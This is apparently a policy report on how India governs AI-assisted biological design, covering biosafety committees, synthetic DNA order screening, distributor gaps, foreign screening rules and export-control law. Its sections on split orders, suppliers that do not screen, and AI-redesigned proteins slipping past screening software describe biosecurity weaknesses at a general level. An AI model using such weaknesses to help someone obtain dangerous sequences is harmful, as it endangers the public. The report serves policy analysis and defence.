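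The new system should make it easier to punish ordinary breaches, because officials no longer have to win a criminal trial. But a ₹15 lakh penalty would hurt a small college far more than a large drug company, for which losing permission to work is probably the bigger threat. An IBSC can suspend a project and confiscate or destroy the material, and an organisation without a registered IBSC cannot do this kind of research. Someone who deliberately makes a biological weapon faces criminal charges under other laws.

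### Synthetic DNA and dual-use research

The Department of Biotechnology's 2017 guidelines treat synthetic DNA much like any other DNA. Introducing either kind into a Risk Group 3 organism, or into an organism on the SCOMET export-control list, is a Category III experiment.

The guidelines also regulate DNA that isn't inside any organism. An IBSC can approve the import, export or exchange of up to 100 micrograms for research, provided the DNA cannot give rise to an infectious agent and does not encode a very potent toxin. If it could do either, the organisation needs permission from RCGM's secretariat, which consults two experts. DBT revised these procedures in 2020. They govern research organisations that move DNA, not how the companies that make DNA screen orders.

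Biosecurity gets less attention than biosafety. In the preface to the 2017 guidelines, DBT promises clarity on both, but the glossary defines only biosafety. DBT's 2020 handbook makes IBSCs responsible for biosecurity as well, and suggests extra locks, inventories, access logs and forms recording who has held each sample. Researchers must report any biosecurity incident to the head of the IBSC within 24 hours, and the IBSC must tell RCGM within 48 hours of the incident. These are sensible precautions against theft, but they don't help a committee decide whether an experiment's results would be dangerous if misused.

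In an annexe on assessing the risks of engineered organisms, the 2017 guidelines list "any possible dual usage" that could endanger people or the environment as something to consider. The single-line entry doesn't explain what counts as dual use or what a committee should do if it finds some.

Other provisions cover some dual-use research indirectly. The guidelines' standard permission to experiment on pathogens in BSL-2 and BSL-3 laboratories applies only if the work will not make the pathogens more virulent or better at surviving. Genetic changes that are likely to cause further harm to health count as Category III. RCGM's secretariat must also approve the import or export of microbes engineered to be more virulent, resist drugs or alter the immune response. This overlaps a good deal with WHO's warning signs for high-consequence research.

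A virologist who openly proposed to make a virus more dangerous would therefore need national approval. But RCGM's task is to check that the precautions and containment are adequate. A laboratory could meet both requirements and still produce results that help an attacker, because containment doesn't stop a researcher from publishing the method or emailing the virus's genetic sequence.

India seems to have no binding policy dedicated to dual-use research. No title in DBT's index mentions the subject. Titles alone can't rule out such a policy, but this fits Sharma and Namdeo's finding that India has no national biosecurity policy.

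### Example: a start-up designs a protein

Suppose a start-up in Bengaluru wants to develop an enzyme to treat a rare disease. It uses a biological design tool to propose 200 versions of a human enzyme and orders DNA for the best 20. It then makes those enzymes in a harmless laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli*, tests them and chooses one to develop as a drug.

| Step | Who sees it under the biosafety rules? |
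|---|---|
| Generating 200 designs on a computer | Nobody |
| Obtaining DNA for 20 of them | The IBSC, if the DNA comes from abroad or counts as an exchange between organisations |
| Putting the DNA into *E. coli* | The IBSC, which the company must inform if this is Category I |
| Purifying the proteins and testing them in the laboratory | The IBSC, as part of the same project |
| Testing the chosen protein's safety in animals | The IBSC, then RCGM under the 2020 procedures |
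| Manufacturing it on a large scale | GEAC, unless an exemption for certain recombinant medicines applies |

Other bodies would also be involved, including an animal ethics committee and eventually the drug regulator. Under the September 2025 change, RCGM may review less of a low-risk project like this one.

A company must set up and register an Institutional Biosafety Committee (IBSC) before it does any genetic engineering, so at least one person outside the company will know the project exists. But it can start putting DNA into bacteria as soon as it has informed the committee, which may not meet for months.

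It is also unclear whether an AI-designed gene belongs in Category I, which is for changes that scientists understand well enough to predict that they are safe. A human enzyme with three small alterations fits that description much more easily than a protein unlike anything in nature, when the main evidence about what the protein does is a model's prediction. Under the Department of Biotechnology's handbook, IBSCs should ask about the donor organism that a gene came from, including whether it causes disease, but a sequence that a model generated from scratch has no donor organism.

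The handbook also calls for comparing the new protein's sequence with those of known toxins and allergens. This should catch a close copy. It would be less reliable for a protein that acts like a toxin but has a different sequence, and design tools may make such proteins easier to produce.

If the company instead set out to redesign a potent toxin, perhaps as a cancer drug, the table's first row would stay the same, and nobody would have to review the designs while they were only on a computer. The later steps would change because work with a very potent toxin needs individual review by the IBSC, RCGM or both before it starts. By then, the design files might have existed for weeks, and several people might have copies.

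### Does review start only when someone makes an organism?

With a few exceptions, the biosafety rules apply only once somebody makes or handles an organism.

Reviewers see some designs before anyone builds them. A researcher who plans a Category II or III experiment has to describe the genetic change in advance, and the IBSC can ask for the full sequence. The rules on imports and exchanges also apply to DNA and proteins on their own. Once an organisation is doing regulated work, the authorities can demand any information they need to administer the rules, which could reasonably include the design files for an engineered microbe.

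The 2017 guidelines do not clearly cover some laboratory methods, such as cell-free protein synthesis, which GPT-5 helped to make cheaper in the experiment with Ginkgo. In this method, no living organism carries the new gene. The guidelines mention recombinant DNA molecules as well as organisms, but almost all of their examples of regulated experiments involve changing a living thing. IBSCs might therefore disagree about whether to review such a project.

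The clearest gap is that people who only design biological material on computers don't have to involve an IBSC. A software company can train a biological design tool, a student can generate sequences on a laptop, and either can publish the results or send them to a laboratory abroad, all without telling an IBSC. Other Indian laws may apply to some of these activities, but the biosafety committees have no role in them. The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee could recommend rules for computer-based biological design, since its job is to follow developments in biotechnology, but it can only advise.

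Committees have good reasons not to review most of this work. A sequence on a computer can't infect anyone, and scientists generate thousands that they never build. A committee that had to read them all would have little time for anything else. These reasons are weaker for the few designs that would be very dangerous if somebody built them. Files are easy to copy, so the person who builds the organism may be at another institution or in another country, where no Indian committee will see the application.

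### How well can IBSCs do the job?

The best argument for relying on IBSCs is that most genetic engineering is routine. If RCGM had to approve every simple experiment, such as making bacteria glow green, it would have less time for experiments that could start an outbreak. IBSC members can also check the freezers in person, and they know things that a committee in Delhi does not, such as which staff have had training and which safety cabinet keeps breaking.

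Under the Department of Biotechnology (DBT) handbook, each IBSC must include at least one outside scientist and an expert nominated by DBT. Projects that need IBSC approval cannot go ahead without the nominee's consent. For work with Risk Group 3 organisms or above, the nominee must also visit the site. The committee uploads its minutes to a DBT website, and the organisation must renew its registration every three years.

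This independence has limits. The head of the organisation, or a senior officer the head chooses, chairs the committee. The organisation also suggests three candidates for the DBT nominee, preferably from nearby institutions, although DBT can pick someone else. Members with a conflict of interest in a project must leave the room while the others discuss it, but this rule doesn't address the more general problem that the head of an organisation usually wants its research to go ahead.

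IBSCs also need to meet only twice a year, or once every quarter if the organisation does higher-risk work. They can meet more often and call emergency meetings, but the minimum suits a laboratory that studies the same gene for three years better than one that uses AI and robots to test hundreds of designs in a few weeks. Researchers must tell the IBSC about changes to their plans, such as a new source of DNA or a new host organism. It is unclear whether each new AI-generated version of a protein counts as such a change.

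The training rules focus on accidents. IBSC members learn about biosafety, the Rules 1989 and the related guidelines, while laboratory staff learn how to handle organisms, treat waste and report incidents. Under the handbook, members should help train researchers in biosecurity, but the detailed training requirements don't include it. No member has to know about security or computational biology. An IBSC could partly fix this under current law by inviting outside experts to advise on a project.

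Critics can also point out that DBT funds biotechnology and helps regulate it. It runs RCGM, nominates a member of every IBSC and supplies GEAC's co-chair. Its handbook describes recent reforms as serving the "promotion, adoption, and popularization" of biotechnology without compromising safety or security. RCGM's other institutional members come from the national councils for medical, agricultural and industrial research, which run laboratories themselves. GEAC and the state committees answer to parts of government other than DBT, but GEAC reviews few ordinary laboratory projects.

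None of this shows that DBT approves unsafe work, and it would be hard to find qualified reviewers with no connection to research. But DBT has conflicting incentives when a quick approval would help the industry and a slow one would be safer.

These weaknesses matter more for misuse than for accidents. If a microbe escapes, the organisation's own staff will probably fall ill first, so its managers have a strong reason to take the IBSC seriously. But a laboratory may never find out if someone uses its published design in an attack years later. Relying on IBSCs is therefore reasonable for everyday laboratory safety, but much harder to defend for deciding which results are too dangerous to produce or share.

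## Who checks orders for synthetic DNA?

When an Indian laboratory orders synthetic DNA, the foreign company that makes it is often the only one able to check whether the sequence is dangerous, and some makers don't check. India has no rule that specifically requires DNA suppliers to screen orders. Most of its synthetic DNA comes from the United States or China through local distributors, and nobody is clearly responsible for finding out who ends up using it. The United States adopted a much stricter policy in November 2026, but it applies only to research the US government funds.

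### Why the order matters

To test a design made on a computer, a biologist usually sends the file to a company, which makes the DNA and ships it. According to the Engineering Biology Research Consortium's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025), short pieces can arrive within 24 hours in many parts of the world, and gene-length pieces in about a week. An Institutional Biosafety Committee (IBSC) may never see a design while it is only a file, so the order is often the first chance for anyone outside the designer's group to look at it.

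*How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a guide from the US think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), compares DNA synthesis with more than 200 other possible points of intervention and finds none as promising. An order for DNA reveals who the buyer is and exactly what they want to make, whereas an order for pipettes reveals almost nothing about the buyer's plans. Long, accurate DNA is also difficult to produce, so only about 200 companies worldwide sell it.

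Staff at Sentinel Bio, a charity that funds work on screening, wrote the guide, so they have a stake in this conclusion. They know of no case in which anyone has used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, so screening is a precaution against a misuse that AI may make easier.

### How a supplier screens an order

Sequence screening starts with software that compares the order with databases of genes from known pathogens and toxins. If part of the order closely matches a sequence of concern, meaning one that helps make an organism or toxin harmful, the software flags it and a staff member reviews it. Most flagged orders are legitimate. Vaccine developers need pieces of dangerous viruses, and many genes in a dangerous microbe serve the same routine functions in its harmless relatives.

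Customer screening is meant to establish that buyers are who they claim to be and have a good reason to want the DNA. The supplier may look up a buyer's institution and publications, and check government sanctions lists. Suppliers use the results together with those of sequence screening. Gammack, writing from inside the industry in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, explains that when a sequence is flagged, the company investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. A virologist at a national institute might only have to confirm her project, while the same order from a new company with no laboratory ought to take much longer to approve, or be refused.

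Staff at Sentinel Bio say they had a short fragment of a dangerous virus's genome sent to their co-working office, and nobody asked them any questions.

Screening software costs suppliers little. Free tools can check thousands of letters of DNA per second, and some run on the supplier's own computers, which keeps customers' designs private. Checking customers costs more because somebody has to read about them. IFP cites a study in which a human reviewer cost $14.04 per customer, while an AI-assisted check cost $1.18 and was at least as accurate. Even the cheaper check is a burden for a company with thin profit margins, especially if a competitor skips it and ships the same day.

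Most existing rules are voluntary. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), an industry group that began promoting screening in 2009, follow a common protocol. The US health department issued its first guidance in 2010. An international standard, ISO 20688-2, also covers both kinds of check, but *Taking Stock of the biosecurity landscape* (Peresson, 2025) notes that it contains few details.

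### Where India's DNA comes from

The best recent account of India's supply chain comes from a workshop that EBRC and the Indian Institute of Science held in Bengaluru on 24 and 25 February 2026. *Governing the code of life*, by Sarawagi and Namdeo, summarises the conclusions of the scientists, officials and company representatives who attended. Most Indian suppliers only resell DNA that other companies make, mainly in the United States or China, and they often do not apply the manufacturer's safety standards. Basic tools, such as an order form for the buyer's institution to complete, are largely absent. No Indian company belongs to the IGSC.

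This seems to conflict with a count by IBBIS, the international biosecurity organisation. In Manifund's *Scaling adoption of synthesis screening outside the US and EU*, a funding appeal, IBBIS says that India has the third-largest number of custom synthesis companies in the world. The difference is probably because IBBIS counts companies that resell DNA as well as those that make it. Some Indian firms may also make short pieces themselves and import longer ones. Either way, a rule that applied only to manufacturers would miss much of the Indian market.

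### One order, from Pune and back

Suppose a researcher at a university in Pune orders a gene from a distributor in Hyderabad, which buys it from a manufacturer in the United States.

| Step | Who could check? | What could they check? |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher plans the order | The university's IBSC, under the biosafety rules on imports | Her project, and the sequence if the committee asks for it |
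| The distributor accepts the order | The distributor | Her identity and institution, though no screening rule requires it |
| The manufacturer receives the order | The manufacturer, if it screens | The sequence, and whatever the distributor has passed on about her |
| The parcel enters India | Customs officers | The paperwork, since they cannot tell from a tube what sequence is inside |
| The distributor delivers the DNA | The distributor | Whether the recipient is the person who ordered it |

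Screening an order well requires information about both the sequence and the customer, which in this chain is split between companies in different countries. The manufacturer has the sequence but may know little about the researcher, while the distributor knows where to send the parcel but may have no one who can judge whether the sequence is dangerous. The manufacturer may also treat the distributor as its customer, in which case it could complete its customer check without learning which university placed the order.

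The IBSC could combine this information, but only if the researcher reports the order. Someone who wanted the DNA for an attack would have no reason to report it. If a person with no laboratory ordered through a distributor who asks no questions, the order might look much like any other to the manufacturer.

It is unclear who would be liable if the DNA helped someone cause harm. A researcher who broke the biosafety rules could face the penalties described earlier, and anyone who deliberately made a weapon could face criminal charges. Liability is harder to assign when a company merely failed to check the buyer. The manufacturer is mainly subject to the law of its own country. Its contract could require the distributor to check buyers, but if the distributor didn't, the manufacturer's usual remedy would be to sue it or stop supplying it. Sarawagi and Namdeo report that responsibilities in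 India remain unclear for both distributors and end users.

### What the workshop proposed

The participants agreed that the distributor problem needs urgent discussion, and possibly laws that assign liability at each step, but they could not agree on how to solve it.

Responsibility for checking orders could fall on the manufacturer, the distributor or the buyer's institution, and each choice has a drawback. The manufacturer is best able to read the sequence, but Indian officials would find it hard to enforce rules against a factory in another country. They could easily reach the distributor, but a small reseller might have to hire a biologist. Checks by the buyer's institution would work well for universities but would miss buyers who don't have an institution. The most practical division may be for the distributor to verify the buyer and pass the details to the manufacturer, which would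 check the sequence. Each would do the part it can do cheaply, although the distributor would have to reveal its customers to a company that might prefer to sell to them directly.

Participants agreed more about universities and research institutes. They favoured using IBSCs to verify who is ordering DNA and why, because the committees already exist. They wanted biosecurity training for committee members to be a priority, and suggested that the Indian Biosafety Knowledge Portal, a government website that researchers already use, could also handle reports about screening. But a committee that meets a few times a year can't review every order for a product that arrives in a week. It would have to approve projects in advance or let one member clear routine orders. A quicker option would be for distributors to ask each institution for its IBSC registration, which would at least show that it does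 this kind of research legally.

For the government, the workshop's main recommendations on screening were to:

- make screening a condition of selling synthetic DNA in India, through a national biosecurity policy and a specific basis in law;
- draw up an official Indian list of sequences of concern, which several ministries would maintain together;
- pay for the training and digital systems that screening needs.

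The participants asked companies to start sooner by voluntarily adopting the IGSC's protocol, adding basic identity checks to their ordering websites and sharing information about suspicious customers. They asked funders to require grant holders to buy from suppliers that screen orders.

The funding condition is probably the easiest of these to introduce, because a funder can change its grant terms without waiting for Parliament. An Indian list of sequences would take longer and might add less. There is no globally agreed list, so India could tailor its own to diseases of local crops and livestock. But foreign manufacturers would have to load it into their software, and they may not do that for a small share of their sales. India could avoid this problem by adding a few sequences to a list that manufacturers already use.

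### How many suppliers screen?

Nobody seems to know how many of the world's DNA suppliers screen their orders, although several writers appear to give a figure. Most of these writers rely on the Global DNA Synthesis Map, which IBBIS published in December 2025. According to Sarawagi and Namdeo, the map shows more than 700 companies, over 500 of which must screen under local policy but do not do so consistently.

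In its description of the map, as reproduced by Longterm Wiki, IBBIS says only that more than 500 of the companies "need to screen orders to guarantee compliance" with local policy, not that any of them is failing to do so. The 700 companies also include resellers and makers of DNA-printing machines.

*Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) uses the same map to report that only a small fraction of suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify. The true fraction may be higher, because some suppliers may screen without advertising it. In 2017, the IGSC estimated that its members had about 80 per cent of the world's commercial gene synthesis capacity, according to the Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities*. That estimate is compatible with the newer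 figures, because a few large companies could screen most of the world's synthetic DNA while hundreds of small ones screen nothing.

The number of companies that screen orders matters more for security than their size, because an attacker needs only one willing supplier. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* argues that a single loosely regulated supplier can undo everyone else's screening. The IFP guide disagrees, because an attacker who can't tell which suppliers screen risks an investigation with each order. Some attackers will give up, and others will leave a trail for the police. In IFP's model, screening improves security very little when few companies do it, starts to improve it quickly once more than 50 to 60 per cent do, and becomes a serious barrier at about 80 per cent.

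The exact percentages depend on assumptions about attackers' behavior that have hardly any evidence behind them. The general argument is sound, but it gives India little reassurance for now, because it holds only if attackers can't identify the suppliers that don't screen, and that information isn't hard to get.

### Screening rules in other countries

Foreign rules matter more to India than they would to a country that made its own DNA.

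| Place | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| United States | Binding conditions on federally funded life science, with full effect in October 2027. Bills to cover the whole market are before Congress. |
| European Union | The proposed Biotech Act includes screening requirements, but is not yet law. |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary guidance. The government has named mandatory screening as a priority. |
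| New Zealand | The government has introduced legislation on screening. |
| China | Screening appears to depend mainly on the companies, some of which belong to the IGSC. |

The United States has gone furthest. On 5 November 2026, the White House replaced a 2024 framework that had relied largely on suppliers' own assurances. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by staff at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes the new policy. Anyone who receives federal money for life science must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from approved suppliers. These suppliers must check every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA), using screening systems that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested. They must also confirm who their customers are, report flagged orders to the authorities and keep records for at least eight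 years. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

Private buyers can use any supplier, so a company that sells only to them has little reason to pay for screening. A future president could also change the policy. NTI wants Congress to extend the rules to every supplier. Many of the larger synthesis companies want this too, because it would stop competitors from undercutting them by skipping the checks.

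Under the American policy, manufacturers and third-party vendors must meet the requirements individually or jointly, according to the CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. India could borrow this approach for its distributors because it would let them divide the work with manufacturers, but neither side could assume that the other had done it.

The EU proposal could apply more widely than the American policy if the final law covers suppliers regardless of who pays for the research. IBBIS expected the EU requirements to arrive in early 2027. The European Commission recognises in its analysis that careful suppliers now lose business to careless ones, according to the Hindustan Times. In Britain, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe estimated that mandatory screening would bring £3.50 in benefits for each £1 spent. Most of that benefit would come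 from preventing pandemics, so the figure depends heavily on how likely an attack is and how often screening would stop one. New Zealand is trying out the idea of building screening into the machines that make DNA.

China is the biggest uncertainty for India. It is one of India's two main sources of synthetic DNA and has about a third of the world's suppliers of gene-length DNA. Several leading Chinese companies have improved their screening, but an Indian distributor that found American checks inconvenient could look for a Chinese manufacturer that screens less.

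Foreign rules may improve screening in India even if the Indian government does not act. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that companies everywhere may adopt screening to keep access to the American market. The IFP guide describes a supplier in Germany that bought a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants. Indian distributors whose customers have American funding would face the same pressure. Most other distributors would not, and they are the least likely to screen already.

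### False alarms

Screening software has to examine a huge number of harmless orders to find a dangerous one. Suppose Indian laboratories place 100,000 orders a year, one of which is malicious, and the software wrongly flags one per cent of the rest (these figures are invented). Staff would have to look into about 1,000 harmless orders to find the malicious one. At $14.04 each, the checks would cost only about $14,000. The bigger problem would be that 1,000 experiments were delayed and reviewers learned to expect every alarm to be false.

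Scientists frustrated by screening may move to suppliers that don't screen, which would make the system less safe. The workshop participants worried about this and wanted screening to be easy for honest users. Advance approval for known laboratories would help, as would better lists of what to flag. Software that flags only genes that contribute to disease raises fewer alarms than software that flags everything from a dangerous organism.

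### Split orders

A buyer can split an order for a suspicious sequence among several suppliers so that none sees the whole. In 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used several suppliers to obtain DNA covering the genome of a historical pandemic virus, as Dirk van der Kley of the Australian National University recounts in a March 2026 commentary for the Singapore institute RSIS.

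Checking shorter pieces helps, which is one reason the American threshold is 50 nucleotides. This matters more now that there are new ways to join short pieces. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026), who fund synthesis screening, now think it is not enough to screen only gene-length orders. They also accept that synthesis screening may become less robust than they had hoped.

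The more complete solution is for suppliers to compare orders, but companies don't want competitors to see their customers' designs. Van der Kley proposes that governments run the customer checks and the shared order databases instead. An Indian database would cover orders through Indian distributors but miss pieces ordered directly from abroad. It would therefore need links to similar systems in other countries, but no other country has a complete one yet.

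### Machines that print DNA in the laboratory

A benchtop synthesiser makes DNA in the user's own laboratory, so there may be no order for a supplier to check. The Arms Control Association reports that newer machines can make pieces of up to 120 nucleotides, and expects this limit to rise. For now, most laboratories that want a whole gene will find it easier to order one. But even if a machine's supplier carefully checks the first buyer, it may know nothing about someone who buys the machine second-hand.

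The new US policy requires benchtop synthesisers bought with federal funding to refuse any job that an approved screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. IFP's *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* also proposes security certification, and says that modern cryptography could allow secure screening even on machines with no internet connection. India could require these safeguards in any machine sold there. Doing so while few laboratories own advanced machines would be easier than modifying or replacing them later. However, according to the guide, nobody works full-time on securing benchtop synthesisers.

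### AI-designed sequences

In October 2025, a study in *Science* showed that some AI-redesigned protein sequences could get past suppliers' screening software. Screening companies issued fixes before the study was published. The researchers did not establish that the designs would be dangerous.

Screening can still miss dangerous orders, because most software looks for resemblance to known threats and AI can design proteins that resemble nothing in a database. Suppliers can use software that predicts what a sequence does, but its predictions will sometimes be wrong. They can also rely more on checking the buyer's identity and institution, which are informative even when the sequence isn't. The workshop suggested regular trials, like the stress tests of banks and computer networks, to find weaknesses before attackers do. Under the US policy, NIST will run such tests.

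This problem is less urgent for India than the distributor gap, though it gets much attention, partly because it is scientifically interesting. The IFP guide points out that an attacker doesn't need AI to evade screening if some suppliers don't screen. Better screening software at a factory in California would not help if a buyer in Pune could get the same DNA from a company that doesn't use it.

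### Should India build a shared screening service?

The Hindustan Times article proposes that India treat screening as a public utility, as it did with digital identity and payments. A shared service would provide staff to help small suppliers and laboratories run open-source screening software, and laboratories in other developing countries could use it too. A body independent of the supporting agency would test the results, and each accreditation would expire unless the supplier passed new tests.

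The main argument for the service is that free software has not been enough. SecureDNA and IBBIS offer free screening tools, but IBBIS finds that suppliers take a median of seven months from first contact to adopt its tool. Someone has to connect the tool to the ordering system, investigate flagged orders, protect commercial secrets and keep records that an auditor can use. A distributor with five employees will struggle to do all this, while a central team could spread the cost over hundreds of companies.

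Routine customer checks would probably be a small part of the total cost. If India had 50,000 buyers of synthetic DNA (an invented figure), checking each of them once would cost between about $59,000 and $702,000 at the prices in the study that IFP cites. Expert staff, security, repeated testing and appeals would probably cost much more, and those costs would recur every year. A service that launched with a large grant and then lost its funding could be worse than no service, because suppliers would keep trusting outdated software.

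Centralisation has its own risks. A database of orders would show what many Indian companies were developing, so it would be a target for theft. The service could reduce this risk by checking sequences without keeping readable copies. If every distributor used one screening system, a sequence that the system missed could be ordered from any of them. The service could reduce this risk by running more than one tool.

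Public information about which suppliers screen orders can also help attackers as well as buyers. The Hindustan Times article proposes letting buyers check instantly whether a supplier's accreditation is active. The IFP guide warns that a public list of suppliers that screen shows attackers which ones to avoid. The new American system will have such a list. The danger is greatest when screening is voluntary and many suppliers are missing from the list. It shrinks if unlisted companies are barred from selling DNA.

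Foreign recognition is another obstacle. A domestic payment system needs to satisfy only Indian regulators, but a screening certificate is much less useful if foreign buyers and governments ignore it. To count under the US policy, an Indian system would have to pass NIST's tests. This is achievable, particularly if India starts from open-source tools that NIST may already be testing, but it would take time.

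The strongest part of the proposal is help with customer checks, because Indian authorities can verify an Indian college or start-up much more easily than an overseas manufacturer can. A modest first version could confirm that a buyer is genuine and give the distributor a code to send to the manufacturer with the order. This would join the two pieces of information that the present supply chain keeps apart and help honest scientists at little-known institutions get DNA faster. A full national screening platform is harder to justify while most manufacturers are abroad and the better ones already screen sequences.

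Either version would need to be at least partly mandatory. The article suggests requiring it first for government-funded research, which would give distributors a reason to join and the service time to fix its mistakes. If use remained voluntary for everyone else, the distributors that most needed checking could stay out and keep delivering sooner than those that took part.

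## What do India's weapons and trade laws forbid?

India punishes making or possessing a biological weapon with up to life in prison. Its export-control list covers dangerous microbes, toxins, some DNA-making machines and related technical information. An unpublished design for a more dangerous virus probably counts as controlled technology when somebody sends it abroad, but a general-purpose biological design tool probably doesn't. Information that anyone may freely share is exempt. Inside India, police mostly can't act until they can show what a person intends to do.

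### The 2005 Act

India's main law against biological weapons is the *Weapons of Mass Destruction and their Delivery Systems (Prohibition of Unlawful Activities) Act* (2005), or the 2005 Act. It defines biological weapons by their purpose and has no list of organisms. A microbe or toxin is a weapon if its type and quantity have no justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Equipment is a weapon if it was specially designed to use such agents for hostile purposes. A vaccine company can therefore keep a small stock of a dangerous bacterium, but a drum of the same bacterium in a garage would probably be a weapon.

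The definition covers toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", so it includes a toxin designed with an AI model as well as one extracted from a plant. Because it depends on purpose and not on a list of organisms, it doesn't need updating whenever somebody designs a new one. However, a prosecutor has to show that there was no peaceful purpose, which is hard when the same material has many legitimate uses.

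The Act contains several offences that matter for biology.

| What the Act forbids | State of mind mentioned in the text | Punishment for a first offence |
|---|---|---|
| Making, acquiring, possessing, developing, transporting or transferring a biological weapon without central government authority | None | Five years to life in prison, and a fine |
| Passing listed materials, equipment or technology to a terrorist or other non-state actor | Intent to aid them | Five years to life in prison, and a fine |
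| Exporting any material, equipment or technology for a weapon | Knowledge that someone intends to use it to design or make one | Six months to five years in prison, and a fine |
| Brokering a forbidden or regulated deal for payment | Knowledge | Six months to five years in prison, and a fine |
| Exporting a listed item outside the rules | None | Six months to five years in prison, and a fine |
| Supplying certain specially notified items to a foreigner in India | Knowledge | A fine of ₹3 lakh to ₹20 lakh |

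The main ban on biological weapons doesn't include the word "knowingly", although the matching ban on transferring nuclear weapons requires knowledge. A prosecutor could argue that Parliament left the word out on purpose. However, Indian courts usually presume that a serious crime requires a guilty mind, and the definition of a weapon also depends on purpose. A courier who didn't know what was in the sealed box they carried should therefore have a good defence.

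The Act applies to Indian citizens abroad as well as to everyone in India. If a company commits an offence, the managers in charge are liable too, unless they prove that they didn't know about it or that they took proper care. But no court can hear a case under the Act until the central government or an officer it has authorised gives permission, so a state police force can't bring one alone. The Act also exempts the central government's own security and defence work, so the restraint on the government comes from the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC).

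According to Journals of India's *Weapons of Mass Destruction and their Delivery Systems (Prohibition of Unlawful Activities)* (2022), a 2022 amendment to the Act bars people from financing prohibited activities and lets the central government freeze or seize their funds to stop them. This lets officials act early, since plotters usually need money before a laboratory.

### What is on the SCOMET list?

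The 2005 Act is mostly about weapons and people who want them, but the SCOMET (Special Chemicals, Organisms, Materials, Equipment and Technologies) list also applies to legitimate exporters. The Directorate General of Foreign Trade (DGFT), part of the commerce ministry, maintains the list. According to the law firm ELP's *SCOMET Update 2025* (2025), exporters need an authorisation for anything on it, unless the rules prohibit the export or allow it on set conditions. The legal basis is Chapter IVA of the Foreign Trade (Development and Regulation) Act, 1992, according to Fiinews (2024).

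A licensing rule lets officials stop an export without having to prove a plot. They can question an export because of the goods being shipped and who will receive them, and refuse it if the answers are poor.

Category 2 of the Ministry of External Affairs' *SCOMET List* (2025) covers bacteria, fungi, parasites, viruses, toxins and plant pathogens. It exempts licensed vaccines and some finished medicines. The list includes the bacterium that causes anthrax, which India's biosafety guidelines put only in Risk Group 2. The two systems classify organisms for different purposes, so a microbe can be fairly easy to work with under the biosafety rules and still need an export licence.

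India puts ricin in a separate category of chemicals whose export it bans outright, because ricin is on the most restrictive schedule of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The ban also covers related technology and software.

Category 2 also controls genetically modified organisms and "genetic elements", such as genomes and plasmids (small loops of DNA), including those made of synthetic DNA. It covers them if they code for a listed toxin, or if they contain genes from a listed organism that pose a significant hazard or could make another organism more harmful. A note lists changes that might make an organism more harmful, much like WHO's warning signs for high-consequence research.

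That note is more useful for deciding whether research could be misused than anything in the Department of Biotechnology's 2017 guidelines, which contain only one line on dual use. It is the government's best description of a dangerous genetic change, but Indian scientists encounter it only when they want to send something abroad. Biosafety committees could start using it now.

### Are DNA synthesisers on the list?

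India's export control list, known as SCOMET, covers automated DNA and RNA synthesisers and assemblers, but only those designed to make continuous strands of more than 1,500 nucleotides in a single run with an error rate below 5 per cent. It also covers the technology and software for developing, producing or using these machines.

The benchtop machines described earlier make pieces of up to 120 nucleotides, far below this threshold, but the control will matter more as the machines improve.

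The SCOMET rule on synthesisers covers only exports. It doesn't limit who in India can buy one or require the machine to screen what it makes. An Indian laboratory that imports one from the United States may need an American export licence, but the SCOMET list doesn't apply to that purchase.

### Software, data and email

Information can count as an export under the list. "Technology" means information, including information in software, that someone could use to develop, make or use goods, or to carry on a business. It can be technical data, such as blueprints, algorithms, models and manuals, or technical assistance, such as training and consulting. So a scientist might need a licence to teach a foreign company a controlled method, even if she sends the company nothing.

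Under the 2005 Act, a transfer happens when technology passes from a person or place in India to a person or place abroad. The definition of technical data mentions disks and tapes, but a transfer does not require a physical shipment, so the Act can most naturally be read as covering a controlled file emailed to a colleague in France. The Act also applies to an Indian citizen or resident who sends controlled technology from one foreign country to another.

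The law is less clear when a researcher in Pune saves such a file to a server in Singapore and nobody else opens it. The file has reached a "place outside India", though no foreigner has learned anything from it. To be safe, an institution could keep controlled files on servers in India or ask DGFT before storing them abroad.

The list has some large exemptions. It doesn't control technology in the public domain, meaning technology with no restrictions on spreading it other than copyright. Software is also exempt if it is on general sale and customers can install it without much help. A general note exempts basic scientific research, defined as work done mainly to gain fundamental knowledge and not aimed at a specific practical goal.

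### Does any of this apply to AI tools?

Category 2 doesn't name AI models, trained weights or biological design tools. It could cover them only through the words "related technology and software", which appear beside most groups of organisms. The list doesn't specify how closely the technology or software must be related to the organisms.

The rules are easiest to apply to a design file. Suppose a virologist uses a design tool to find a change that would help a listed virus evade a vaccine, and she hasn't published the result. She would probably need a licence to email the file abroad, because it contains information that someone could use to produce a controlled organism. The file isn't itself a "genetic element", since that term refers to physical material. Giving the file to an Indian colleague in the next office would not be an export.

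If she publishes the sequence, the controls stop applying once anyone can read it and pass it on, because it is then in the public domain. Publishing it might itself be an unlicensed transfer, since foreigners will read the paper, but the list doesn't address this directly. This is awkward for biosecurity, because she may need permission to email the sequence privately to one trusted colleague even though the controls soon stop covering a paper that everyone can read.

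Category 2 is also less likely to cover designs that resemble nothing in nature. An AI-generated protein could act like a listed toxin without being one, and its gene might not belong to any listed organism. The 2005 Act would still cover the protein itself if somebody made it for a hostile purpose.

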